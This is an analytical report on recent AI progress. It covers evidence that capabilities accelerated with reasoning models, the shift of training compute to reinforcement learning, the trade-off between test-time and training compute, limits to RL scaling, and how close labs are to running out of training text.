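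In April 2026 the same analysts tested the question again, with a harder test, in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). They used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. They compared eight kinds of trend, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that would reach infinity on a particular date.

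They judged each trend by how well it predicted the results of models it had not yet been fitted to (cross-validation), because a trend with too many free parameters can match old results closely and still predict new ones poorly. For the ECI, they first fitted each trend to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones. Then they added the next model, refitted the trends and predicted again. The main measure was the average error over the six months after each fit.

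Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. Across the other three, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher, and their line rose two to three times as fast. The analysts credit reasoning models with the acceleration mainly for this reason. Several upward-curving trends did nearly as well on individual measures, so the analysts could not determine an exact rate of growth.

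In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated progress at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The trend for reasoning models stayed linear through the last record-setting model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 of June 2026, so the faster progress had lasted at least 21 months.

For simplicity, the update counts every model released after GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 as a reasoning model. The two groups therefore differ partly in age, and the reasoning line also reflects anything else that improved after that date, such as the training data.

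DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from December 2024, scored 133.1 on the ECI, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7 a month later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says both started from the same base model, so a difference in pre-training can't explain the gap. The 6.6-point gap is slightly more than a year's progress on the non-reasoning line, and the two margins of error don't overlap. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says DeepSeek had already trained V3 to imitate some of the R1 series' reasoning, so the true effect could be larger.

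This comparison shows that a large gain was possible without a larger base model, but it can't separate the effect of RL from that of longer answers. Epoch AI notes the same problem across the field, because labs scaled up RL, lengthened chains of thought and increased inference compute within a few months of each other.

### Progress on tasks that a computer can check

The main weakness of all these dates is the choice of tasks. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, the same kinds of checkable tasks on which labs trained their reasoning models. Epoch AI acknowledges that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to check.

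A single straight line predicted WeirdML scores best, which suggests no break when the first reasoning models arrived. This may be because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, unlike most recent RL training. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before those models, so a real break could easily go undetected.

The ECI also has no natural unit. Going from 120 to 130 points may not be as large an improvement as going from 140 to 150, so "90% faster" describes the index more reliably than intelligence itself. The measures are evidence that AI improved faster at mathematics and coding from 2024 onwards, but they don't show whether its writing or advice did too.

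### When did the compute move?

The share of training compute that goes to RL is a more direct sign of a lab's priorities, but labs publish very little about it. The available figures are:

| Model | Compute for RL or post-training | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 0.2% of total processor time, for all post-training | Company figure |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025 | 3.75% of pre-training | Outside estimate |
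| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | About 19% of pre-training, for all added training | Outside estimate |
| o3, April 2025 | Ten times as much as o1 | Company claim |
| o3, April 2025 | 10% of pre-training | Outside estimate |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | On the scale of pre-training | Company claim, reported second-hand |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 10% to 100% of pre-training | Outside estimate |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 1% to 100% of pre-training, for all added training | Outside assumption |
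| Composer 1.5, 2026 | More than the base model's pre-training | Company claim, reported second-hand |

DeepSeek's figures for V3 are the most precise. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.664 million processor-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. These figures don't include the training of R1, for which outside estimates differ. Epoch AI's estimate of about 19% is five times the figure that Khatri and colleagues give for R1-Zero. R1 went through more stages of training than R1-Zero, but the gap also shows how rough such estimates are.

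The tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3, which OpenAI (2025) also claimed in its written announcement of o3, shows the direction of change but not how RL compute compared with pre-training compute. A tenfold increase would bring RL to 10% of pre-training compute if o1 had used 1%, or make the two equal if o1 had used 10%. Epoch AI assumes 10% for o3. Redwood Research guesses that RL for o3 took as much compute as GPT-4's pre-training, which would make the share roughly half if o3's base model took about as much compute as GPT-4o.

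xAI made the boldest claim by a frontier lab in 2025. It said it had used its cluster of 200,000 processors to train Grok 4's reasoning at the scale of pre-training, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding*. Outsiders can't check this, because xAI published no description of its training methods at launch, as *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* (2025) points out. Epoch AI treats equality with pre-training as the upper limit and its own figure for o3 as the lower one.

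The industry as a whole probably had not reached that point. In June 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that labs were generally spending little on RL compared with pre-training. By January, two of its analysts, Kourabi and Patel (2026), were attributing major capability gains to scaling RL compute and describing labs as intensely focused on it. That is informed opinion about a trend, and it doesn't establish that RL had overtaken pre-training.

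The only specific claim from 2026 comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor said that RL for Composer 1.5 took more compute than pre-training its base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). The article concludes that post-training now uses more compute than pre-training at frontier labs, but Cursor is not a frontier lab, and RL can more easily use more compute than pre-training when the base model is small.

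All these figures describe the training of a finished model. Final training runs accounted for only a small share of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, according to Epoch AI. A lab could therefore have moved most of its experiments to RL well before the change appeared in a released model.

The shift also shows up in pre-training budgets with the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, with a range of 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Even the top of that range is below the rough outside estimate of 3 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5.

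### The candidate dates

| Date | What changed | Basis | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | The best ECI score began to rise faster | Outside analysis | The 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI released o1-preview | Public launch | The research behind it began earlier |
| October 2024 | METR's time horizon began to grow faster | Outside analysis | The result depends on the choice of tasks |
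| April 2025 | OpenAI released o3, with ten times o1's RL compute | Company claim | OpenAI gave no share of total compute |
| July 2025 | xAI said Grok 4's RL matched the scale of pre-training | Company claim | xAI published no training methods |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 | Outside estimates | OpenAI published neither figure |
| By May 2026 | Cursor said RL had overtaken pre-training for Composer 1.5 | Company claim | Cursor is not a frontier lab |

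September 2024 is the best date for when test-time compute scaling became a public strategy, and the DeepSeek comparison supports the view that reasoning models caused a real jump in scores. The evidence suggests that a large shift in training compute happened in 2025, after capability scores had already begun to rise faster. None of these dates marks the end of progress in pre-training, and the losses OpenAI published in November 2026 show a separate break in 2026.

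## Why did longer reasoning pay better than a larger model, and how far can it go?

In 2024, a lab that wanted better answers to hard problems could train a model ten times as large or let its existing model write for longer. The larger model would cost ten times as much to train on the same text and ten times as much per token to run, even on easy questions. Longer reasoning took a little extra training, and the lab could save it for the questions that benefited. That made it better value, though partly because labs had spent so little on reinforcement learning (RL) until then. Experiments from 2026 suggest that RL works best on a well-trained base model, so reasoning doesn't make pre-training unnecessary.

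### How a longer answer becomes a better one

A model spends roughly the same compute on every token it writes, so if it answers a hard problem immediately, the whole calculation must fit into the few tokens of the answer. Writing out intermediate steps lets each new token build on earlier results, so a model of the same size can do a much longer calculation.

A base model makes poor use of that extra length, probably because most published solutions leave out the false starts. RL rewards correct final answers without prescribing a way of reasoning. If checking a result or abandoning a failed approach leads to more correct answers, the model learns to do it more often, and its chains of thought grow longer. OpenAI says o1 learned this way to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the current one failed.

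This training requires answers that a program can check, and the gains varied by subject. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 59.5% in physics and o1 scored 92.8%. In biology, where fewer questions require a long calculation, the score rose only from 61.6% to 69.2%. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing and language tasks.

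Repeated attempts are another way to spend compute on an answer. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of 64 independent attempts is correct is 96%. But someone still has to pick out the correct answer. A majority vote works only if the correct answer is more common than any wrong one, which is unlikely when 95% of the attempts fail.

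OpenAI's results on the 2024 AIME competition show how much voting depends on the model:

| Model | One attempt | Most common answer of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

GPT-4o with 64 attempts did far worse than o1-preview with one. Repetition therefore could not replace the reasoning training.

Selection is easier in programming, because software can run each candidate solution. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem. For each problem, the system wrote many candidates and chose 50 using the public test cases, tests it had written and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for 50 candidates chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per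 problem, it scored 362 points without a selection strategy, enough for a gold medal. In that case the contest's grader identified the correct solutions, but people with an open research question or a business decision have no such grader.

### How to read o1's two curves

In OpenAI's two charts for o1, accuracy rises in a nearly straight line with RL compute and with test-time compute, but the horizontal axes are logarithmic. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that such a line means compute must grow exponentially for accuracy to rise steadily.

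OpenAI left the numbers off those axes. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used a later, labeled version to work out that each chart covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, extra test-time compute raised accuracy on AIME from roughly 20% to 80%, and extra RL raised it from roughly 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 percentage points at test time and about 16 in training.

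The slopes don't show which option costs less, because the two axes measure different kinds of spending. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer* notes that a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training once, but cannot spend that much on each answer. The training chart also leaves out pre-training. Epoch AI reasons in *How far can reasoning models scale* that if its axis measured total compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with highly incomplete pre-training.

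Neither chart includes a larger base model, so neither shows whether a lab with a fixed budget would gain more from longer reasoning or from a larger model. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) had compared the two a month before o1-preview, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They gave a small Google model extra compute on competition mathematics, either to revise its answers or to search among candidate solutions while a second model scored the steps. For the same total compute, the small model could beat one about 14 times as large on problems that it already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, additional pre-training helped more than extra test-time compute.

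The models in that experiment are now old, but the exception follows from the formula for repeated attempts. If the chance of success is 0.01% per attempt, 64 attempts raise it only to 0.6%. A better base model or better training has to raise the starting probability first.

### What longer reasoning costs

For a model with N parameters, training on D tokens costs about 6ND operations and writing T tokens costs about 2NT, so the two are equal when T = 3D. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, use overtakes training after 45 trillion tokens. How soon that happens depends on the length of the replies:

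| Tokens per reply | Replies until use overtakes training | Time at 100 million replies a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 billion | 450 days |
| 30,000 | 1.5 billion | 15 days |

The figure of 100 million replies a day is invented. The estimate also omits the compute for reading prompts and the extra compute for handling very long texts, so use would overtake training sooner than the table shows.

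The number of parameters cancels out of this calculation. A model ten times as large, trained on the same text, reaches the same point after the same number of tokens, but costs ten times as much to train and use. Longer answers increase the cost of use but not of pre-training.

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters, writing 30,000 tokens per reply, answers as well as one with 700 billion parameters writing 1,000 tokens. Training on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations for the small model and 6.3 × 10^25 for the large one. Each reply takes 4.2 × 10^15 operations from the small model and 1.4 × 10^15 from the large one. The small model uses less total computation for the first 20 billion replies, or about 200 days at 100 million replies a day, and the large model uses less after that.

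More generally, a small model can write k times as many tokens as one M times its size for the same total compute, where

k = M + 3(M − 1) × D/T

and T is the number of tokens that the larger model would write over its lifetime. With M = 10 and D = 15 trillion, k is 415 if the larger model would write only 1 trillion tokens. It falls towards 10 as use grows. Long reasoning is therefore most attractive for a model that people use rarely, and a larger model for one they use heavily.

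That comparison assumes that the small model reasons at length on every question, which few labs would choose. If only one reply in ten uses 30,000 tokens and the rest use 1,000, the small model averages about 5.5 × 10^14 operations per reply, less than half as many as the large one. It then takes less compute both to train and to use, however many replies it writes. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) similarly notes that a company can use 1,000 times as much compute on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple question, whereas a larger model uses more on everything. This flexibility is probably the main economic reason longer reasoning paid better.

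Longer reasoning also takes more time. On 400 public tasks from the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, o1 took 70 hours and GPT-4o took 30 minutes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results*. And if each answer takes a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks at once.

It is less clear how much further this can go. Ord cites an estimate that increasing test-time compute tenfold improves performance as much as increasing pre-training compute by three to ten times, and that the gains often level off after a few factors of ten. A similar estimate is that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute, the size of the jump from one GPT generation to the next, takes about 1,000 times the test-time compute. But the work behind these estimates dates from 2021 and 2023, and some of it is about board games. Models trained to reason may use extra tokens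 better than the models in those studies did.

### How much of the gain comes from RL alone?

Ord measured RL's own contribution by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He used Epoch AI data to plot accuracy against answer length in tokens. The reasoning model's results lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He defined the RL boost as the gap between the older model's score and that line at the same answer length. The rest of the improvement came from longer answers.

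| Benchmark | RL boost | Boost from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Two Epoch AI analysts, Anson Ho and Arden Berg, had used the same data to suggest that about half of the gain came from RL. They compared the older model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode off. Even so, the newer model wrote about twice as many tokens as the older one, so some of the gain they credited to RL came from longer answers, which Ord's method corrects for.

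Ord's results come from one pair of models, and he had to guess how they were related. If Anthropic had also improved the base model, the boost from RL would be even smaller. A straight line also can't continue as scores approach 100%, although he found that curves gave a similar split.

Most of the boost from longer reasoning would not have existed without RL, which made the long chains of thought productive, so the percentages are not a division of credit. They are a better guide to who pays for the gain. On the mock AIME, nearly all of the improvement adds to the cost of answering each question.

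### How far can RL scale?

For later models, Ord used a chart from OpenAI's o3 launch that tracks o1 and then o3 through RL training. Accuracy on a version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute typically produces about the same gain. OpenAI's comparisons of the finished models fit the same relationship, since o3 had about ten times o1's RL compute and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score.

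GPT-5 also needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond. Ord notes that this would be consistent with another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's RL compute, and other improvements could also have reduced the number of tokens.

Even with such poor returns, RL was worth scaling while it added little to the total cost of training. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pre-training, a factor of 5.5. Epoch AI likewise expects RL scaling to slow once it matches pre-training, because RL can then grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. Pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024. At that pace a tenfold increase takes 17 months, whereas OpenAI released o3 only seven months after o1-preview.

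Ord estimates that matching the gain from one GPT generation through RL alone would take a millionfold increase in RL compute, which no company could afford. He links the poor returns to how little a model learns from each RL attempt. In pre-training, the model is given the correct answer for every token, but in RL it may get only a single right-or-wrong mark for thousands of tokens. In November 2025 he expected one or two more jumps from increasing RL compute ten- or a hundredfold, after which RL scaling would no longer be cheap.

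The millionfold figure is uncertain because Ord multiplied two rough estimates. He assumes that a hundredfold increase in training equals three factors of ten in test-time compute, and that RL needs twice as many factors of ten as test-time compute. If RL needed only one and a half times as many, the figure would be about 30,000. That is still a very large increase in compute, so the estimate is reliable as a sign that returns are poor, but not as a measure of how poor.

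A tenfold increase in RL can also save more compute than it uses, even after RL has caught up with pre-training. Take a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, with as much compute used for RL as for pre-training. Ten times as much RL would add 54ND operations. If the model then needed only a third as many tokens per answer, the saving would match the added compute after answers that would have taken the old model about 610 trillion tokens. At 100 million replies a day, each 30,000 tokens long from the old model, this would take about 200 days. A lab with heavy use could therefore justify the run if it had the chips.

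Some readers objected to Ord's essays on the grounds that labs would find more efficient RL methods and had good reason to keep them secret, although others saw no evidence that a breakthrough was near. One reader noted that xAI's chart of RL compute for Grok 4 has no numbers, and that xAI may use its compute less efficiently than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Another estimated that better algorithms and hardware together would still multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years, even if budgets stopped growing. Ord's figures leave out such progress because he was asking what labs gain by adding chips to existing methods.

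Others denied that the returns to pre-training had fallen much. Ord answered that the scaling law for loss might well still hold, but said he was talking about the practical value of each tenfold increase. If a lab trained a model on an endless supply of nursery rhymes, he wrote, its prediction errors would keep falling, but it would not become much more useful.

Results from Khatri and colleagues partly support the critics. They used more than 400,000 processor-hours to compare RL methods and found that the methods had different performance ceilings, so OpenAI's slope is not a fixed property of RL. Some methods that did better early in training had lower ceilings. Raising the maximum answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the final level, and larger batches of problems had a similar effect. When they repeated a run three times, the estimated ceiling varied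 by about 0.02, so the larger differences between methods are unlikely to be chance.

But their S-curves also imply a limit that Ord's straight line leaves out. They report a steepness of about 2 for their best method, which under their formula means that a ninefold increase in RL compute takes a model from 10% to 90% of its total gain. After that, more training of the same kind achieves little. OpenAI's line continued over a 10,000-fold increase, so either its curve was much flatter or OpenAI changed something during that increase, such as the problems, the answer length or the base model. OpenAI hasn't published enough to tell which.

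### Does reasoning replace pre-training?

If RL mainly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it can already produce, the base model limits what RL can achieve. If RL teaches new ways of reasoning, a lab could rely less on pre-training. Researchers test this by comparing how many problems the base model and the RL-trained model solve with one attempt per problem and with many. When the RL-trained model solves more with one attempt but the base model solves more with 1,024, RL has made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve without widening the range it can solve.

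*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, from October 2026, found that RL can either raise or lower the share of problems a model solves when it gets many attempts. The experiments used RL to train Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. In mathematics, RL usually raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised Qwen's accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

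The researchers also compared the strategies in Qwen's solutions to 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after it. However, 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that the base model never used in its attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while the RL-trained model used a faster search in 11 of its 16 attempts.

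Sixteen attempts are too few to show that these strategies were new to the model. A strategy that the base model uses in 5% of attempts has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of the 16. The evidence fits a model that already used these strategies rarely and learned to use them more often.

Qwen and Gemma were trained on the same mathematics problems, but on many tasks outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse. A lab therefore can't assume that RL on checkable problems will improve everything else its model does.

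The most direct evidence on how RL depends on pre-training comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pre-trained small language models on records of human games and then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models with RL on chess puzzles, rewarding them only if they got every move right. Using chess let them vary pre-training and RL separately, which is too expensive to do with large language models.

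Models with a lower pre-training loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. The rank correlation was 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL they compared and 0.99 at the largest, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. Models that had seen more games also improved faster as RL compute grew. Shen and colleagues combined both effects in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

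Here R is the score after RL, L the pre-training loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pre-training tokens and C the RL compute. f is the expected score at a reference amount of RL compute, C_ref, and g is the number of points each tenfold increase in RL compute adds. Better pre-training therefore raises the score at a given amount of RL compute and increases the gain from further RL.

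As the total compute budget increased, the best share for RL grew from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. The formula gives projected shares of about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. Moving compute towards RL was therefore the right response to a growing budget, even though pre-training still worked and took most of the compute.

Frontier labs can't rely on these percentages, because the largest budget in the projections was 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The best split between pre-training and RL also depends on the goal. When the models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, RL helped the larger ones little, and more pre-training was often the better use of compute. On hard puzzles, RL raised the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely before, but it also reinforced wrong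 ones.

The same pattern appeared in a language model. Shen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model mostly on mathematical text and saved 14 versions at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then gave each version the same RL on mathematics problems. Versions with a lower pre-training loss scored higher, and longer pre-training made RL more productive.

A larger base model is not always a better one for RL. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tested size and data separately, starting from a model with one billion parameters and 50 billion tokens of pre-training. A model four times as large, trained on the same text, was better before RL, but RL improved it only slightly more than it improved the small model. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the small model's training substantially increased its gains from RL on a mathematics test. The base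 model's success rate over several attempts at the training problems also predicted how much RL would help, as one would expect if RL can reinforce only solutions that the model sometimes finds.

Khatri and colleagues found a larger benefit from a bigger model. Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token and stores many more, outperformed their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much RL compute and had a much higher estimated performance ceiling. But the two models also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

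Together these experiments make it unlikely that reasoning will replace pre-training. They suggest that labs moved compute to RL because it had been neglected, and that better pre-training, especially on relevant text, will raise the returns to RL. As RL becomes as expensive as pre-training, improving the base model should become more attractive again. The main uncertainty is whether these results hold at frontier scale, because no lab has published a comparison of the same RL applied to two frontier base models that differ only in their pre-training.

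Long reasoning can also produce training data. A lab can use a lot of test-time compute to solve hard problems, then train the next model on the solutions so that it needs fewer tokens to reach them. The lab would do the long reasoning once and keep some of the benefit in every later answer. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on data from many runs of o1. If this approach works well, extra test-time compute could revive pre-training by supplying new text.

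## How close are the labs to running out of training data?

The largest disclosed training sets contain 33 to 36 trillion tokens, perhaps a third of the usable text on the public web. Labs can also repeat text, have models rewrite it, and buy text that isn't public, so they probably won't run out of tokens in the next year or two. High-quality text is scarcer, and a shortage of it may already have reduced the gains from larger models.

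Labs can run short of text because demand for it grows much faster than supply. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a training run that makes the best use of its compute needs twice as many tokens when that compute grows fourfold. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pre-training compute grows fourfold a year and web text by only 3%. After five years at those rates, a lab would need 32 times as much text, but the amount of text on the web would have grown by only 16%. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists kinds of text that are already scarce: languages other than English, good code, mathematics and medicine.

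### How much text is there?

The best-known estimate of how much text is on the indexed web comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues' *Will we run out of data?* (2022), whose current version uses figures from 2024. They estimated that Google's index holds 250 billion web pages. Data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, suggest that an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Together, these central figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each figure, gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl alone contains about 130 trillion.

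Much of this text is too low in quality to be useful. Based on earlier filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues judged that labs could use 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without hurting performance. They then multiplied that amount by three to five because a model can learn from the same text more than once. The two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. Only about 100 trillion usable tokens are distinct, taking the middle of their ranges.

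The demand forecast combined two projections. One started with training sets of about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and assumed they would keep growing 2.4 times a year. The other estimated their size from forecasts of training compute, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. Together, the projections imply that a single training run will need the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. That run would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, about 170 times outsiders' rough estimate for GPT-4.5.

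The shortage comes sooner if labs train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run. With five times as many tokens per parameter, a training run with the same compute uses about 2.2 times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that labs would then run out of text a year earlier, with a training run of about 6 × 10^27 operations.

Some developers use far more tokens per parameter. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger V4 model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 per active parameter. At this ratio, a training run of only 1.4 × 10^27 operations would need 400 trillion tokens. However, Villalobos and colleagues note that the models with the most training compute usually have lower ratios, because extra training is so expensive at that size.

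### How much text do labs already use?

Companies that release their models' parameters often disclose how many tokens they trained them on. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists the figures for Meta's Llama models, and *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives Alibaba's figure for Qwen3. The other figures below come from the developers' reports: *DeepSeek-V4*, *Kimi K2* (2025), *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026).

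| Model | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Solar Open 2 | 2026 | 12 trillion |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |

Training sets grew almost ninefold between Llama 2 and Llama 3, but the largest one listed here for 2026 is slightly smaller than the largest for 2025. If the historical trend had continued from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, the largest would now be about 58 trillion. If growth resumed at that pace from 33 trillion, training sets would reach the effective stock of 400 trillion tokens in about three years. The forecast's median of 2028 therefore looks slightly early for these developers, although its range still looks reasonable.

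The pause could mean that good text is running short. If 10% to 40% of Common Crawl is good text, that is 13 to 52 trillion tokens, close to the range in the table, so some developers may already have used most of it. But they may also have lacked the compute to train on more tokens. By the usual formula, pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10^25 operations, a thirtieth of the estimate for GPT-4.5.

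The figures are also hard to compare. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with other developers' tokenizers, which cut text into smaller pieces. Solar Open 2's total includes repeated text because, after 10 trillion tokens of general training, its developers filtered the same collection more strictly and trained the model on the best of it for another trillion tokens.

### Repeating the same text

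A lab can get more out of a limited dataset by training on it several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by training more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. One 8.7-billion-parameter model made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size made one pass over 178 billion. The model trained on repeated text had a loss only 0.5% higher.

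They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of tokens in the original text, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes over the text are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much.

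This formula overestimates the benefit of repeating data many times. Kim and colleagues found that after too many passes, the loss on held-out text starts to rise because the model fits details of its training text that don't carry over to new text. They point out that Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most such runs when fitting the formula.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided this problem by comparing each repeated run directly with runs on fresh text. Their main experiments used models with 23 million to 361 million parameters and up to 16 passes. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes with 300. In a separate experiment with a fixed collection of text, the best number of passes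 fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model.

With a fixed collection, more compute also stops helping at some point, whether the lab spends it on a larger model or on more passes over the data. In Chai and Xiong's fit, this point came after about 5.5 passes, with roughly three unique tokens per parameter. For 30 trillion unique tokens, those ratios give a model of about 9 trillion parameters and a training run of around 9 × 10^27 operations, 30 times the estimate for GPT-4.5. This is a very long extrapolation from such small models, but it suggests that repetition could support another large increase in pre-training if the additional parameters and passes behave as they do at small scale.

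Kim and colleagues studied how much a lab could improve a model with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this by using up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that discourages overfitting by keeping the parameters small. The loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model trained with standard methods.

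Combining the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. Standard methods would need 5.17 times as much text to match that, but the estimate assumes infinitely many models of infinite size. The best combination actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what standard methods would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. If each model made 16 passes over the text, training them took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as training one model, sized for that amount of text, in a single pass. No lab could increase its compute that much at frontier scale, and doing so would reduce the data needed by less than a factor of four.

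Some of the gains take less compute. Stronger weight decay alone helped about as much as doubling the amount of text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) randomly hid parts of the input during training and estimated that this helped as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Kim and colleagues found similar savings with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but DeepSeek used about 20,000 times as much text for V4-Pro.

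### Rewriting text with models

Developers also use existing models to generate training text. For the model Trinity Large, the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion were rewritten web text, and most of the rest were multilingual text and code. If all the generated text went into the 20-trillion-token collection from which the developers drew the training set, it made up about 40% of that collection.

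*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open data collection that is only about a quarter web and question-answering text by file size. Most of the rest is worked mathematics, programming exercises, rewritten text and examples of reasoning or planning. The number of web pages is therefore becoming a poorer guide to how much training text a lab can obtain.

Villalobos and colleagues warn that repeatedly training on model-written text can make a model's output more uniform and less realistic, but say that mixing in human text reduces the problem. Kim and colleagues generated text with a 300-million-parameter model, mixed it with the original 200 million training tokens, and trained a new model of the same size from scratch. The new model did much better than the one that wrote the text. Synthetic text can therefore help even without a stronger model to write it, at least when real text is very scarce.

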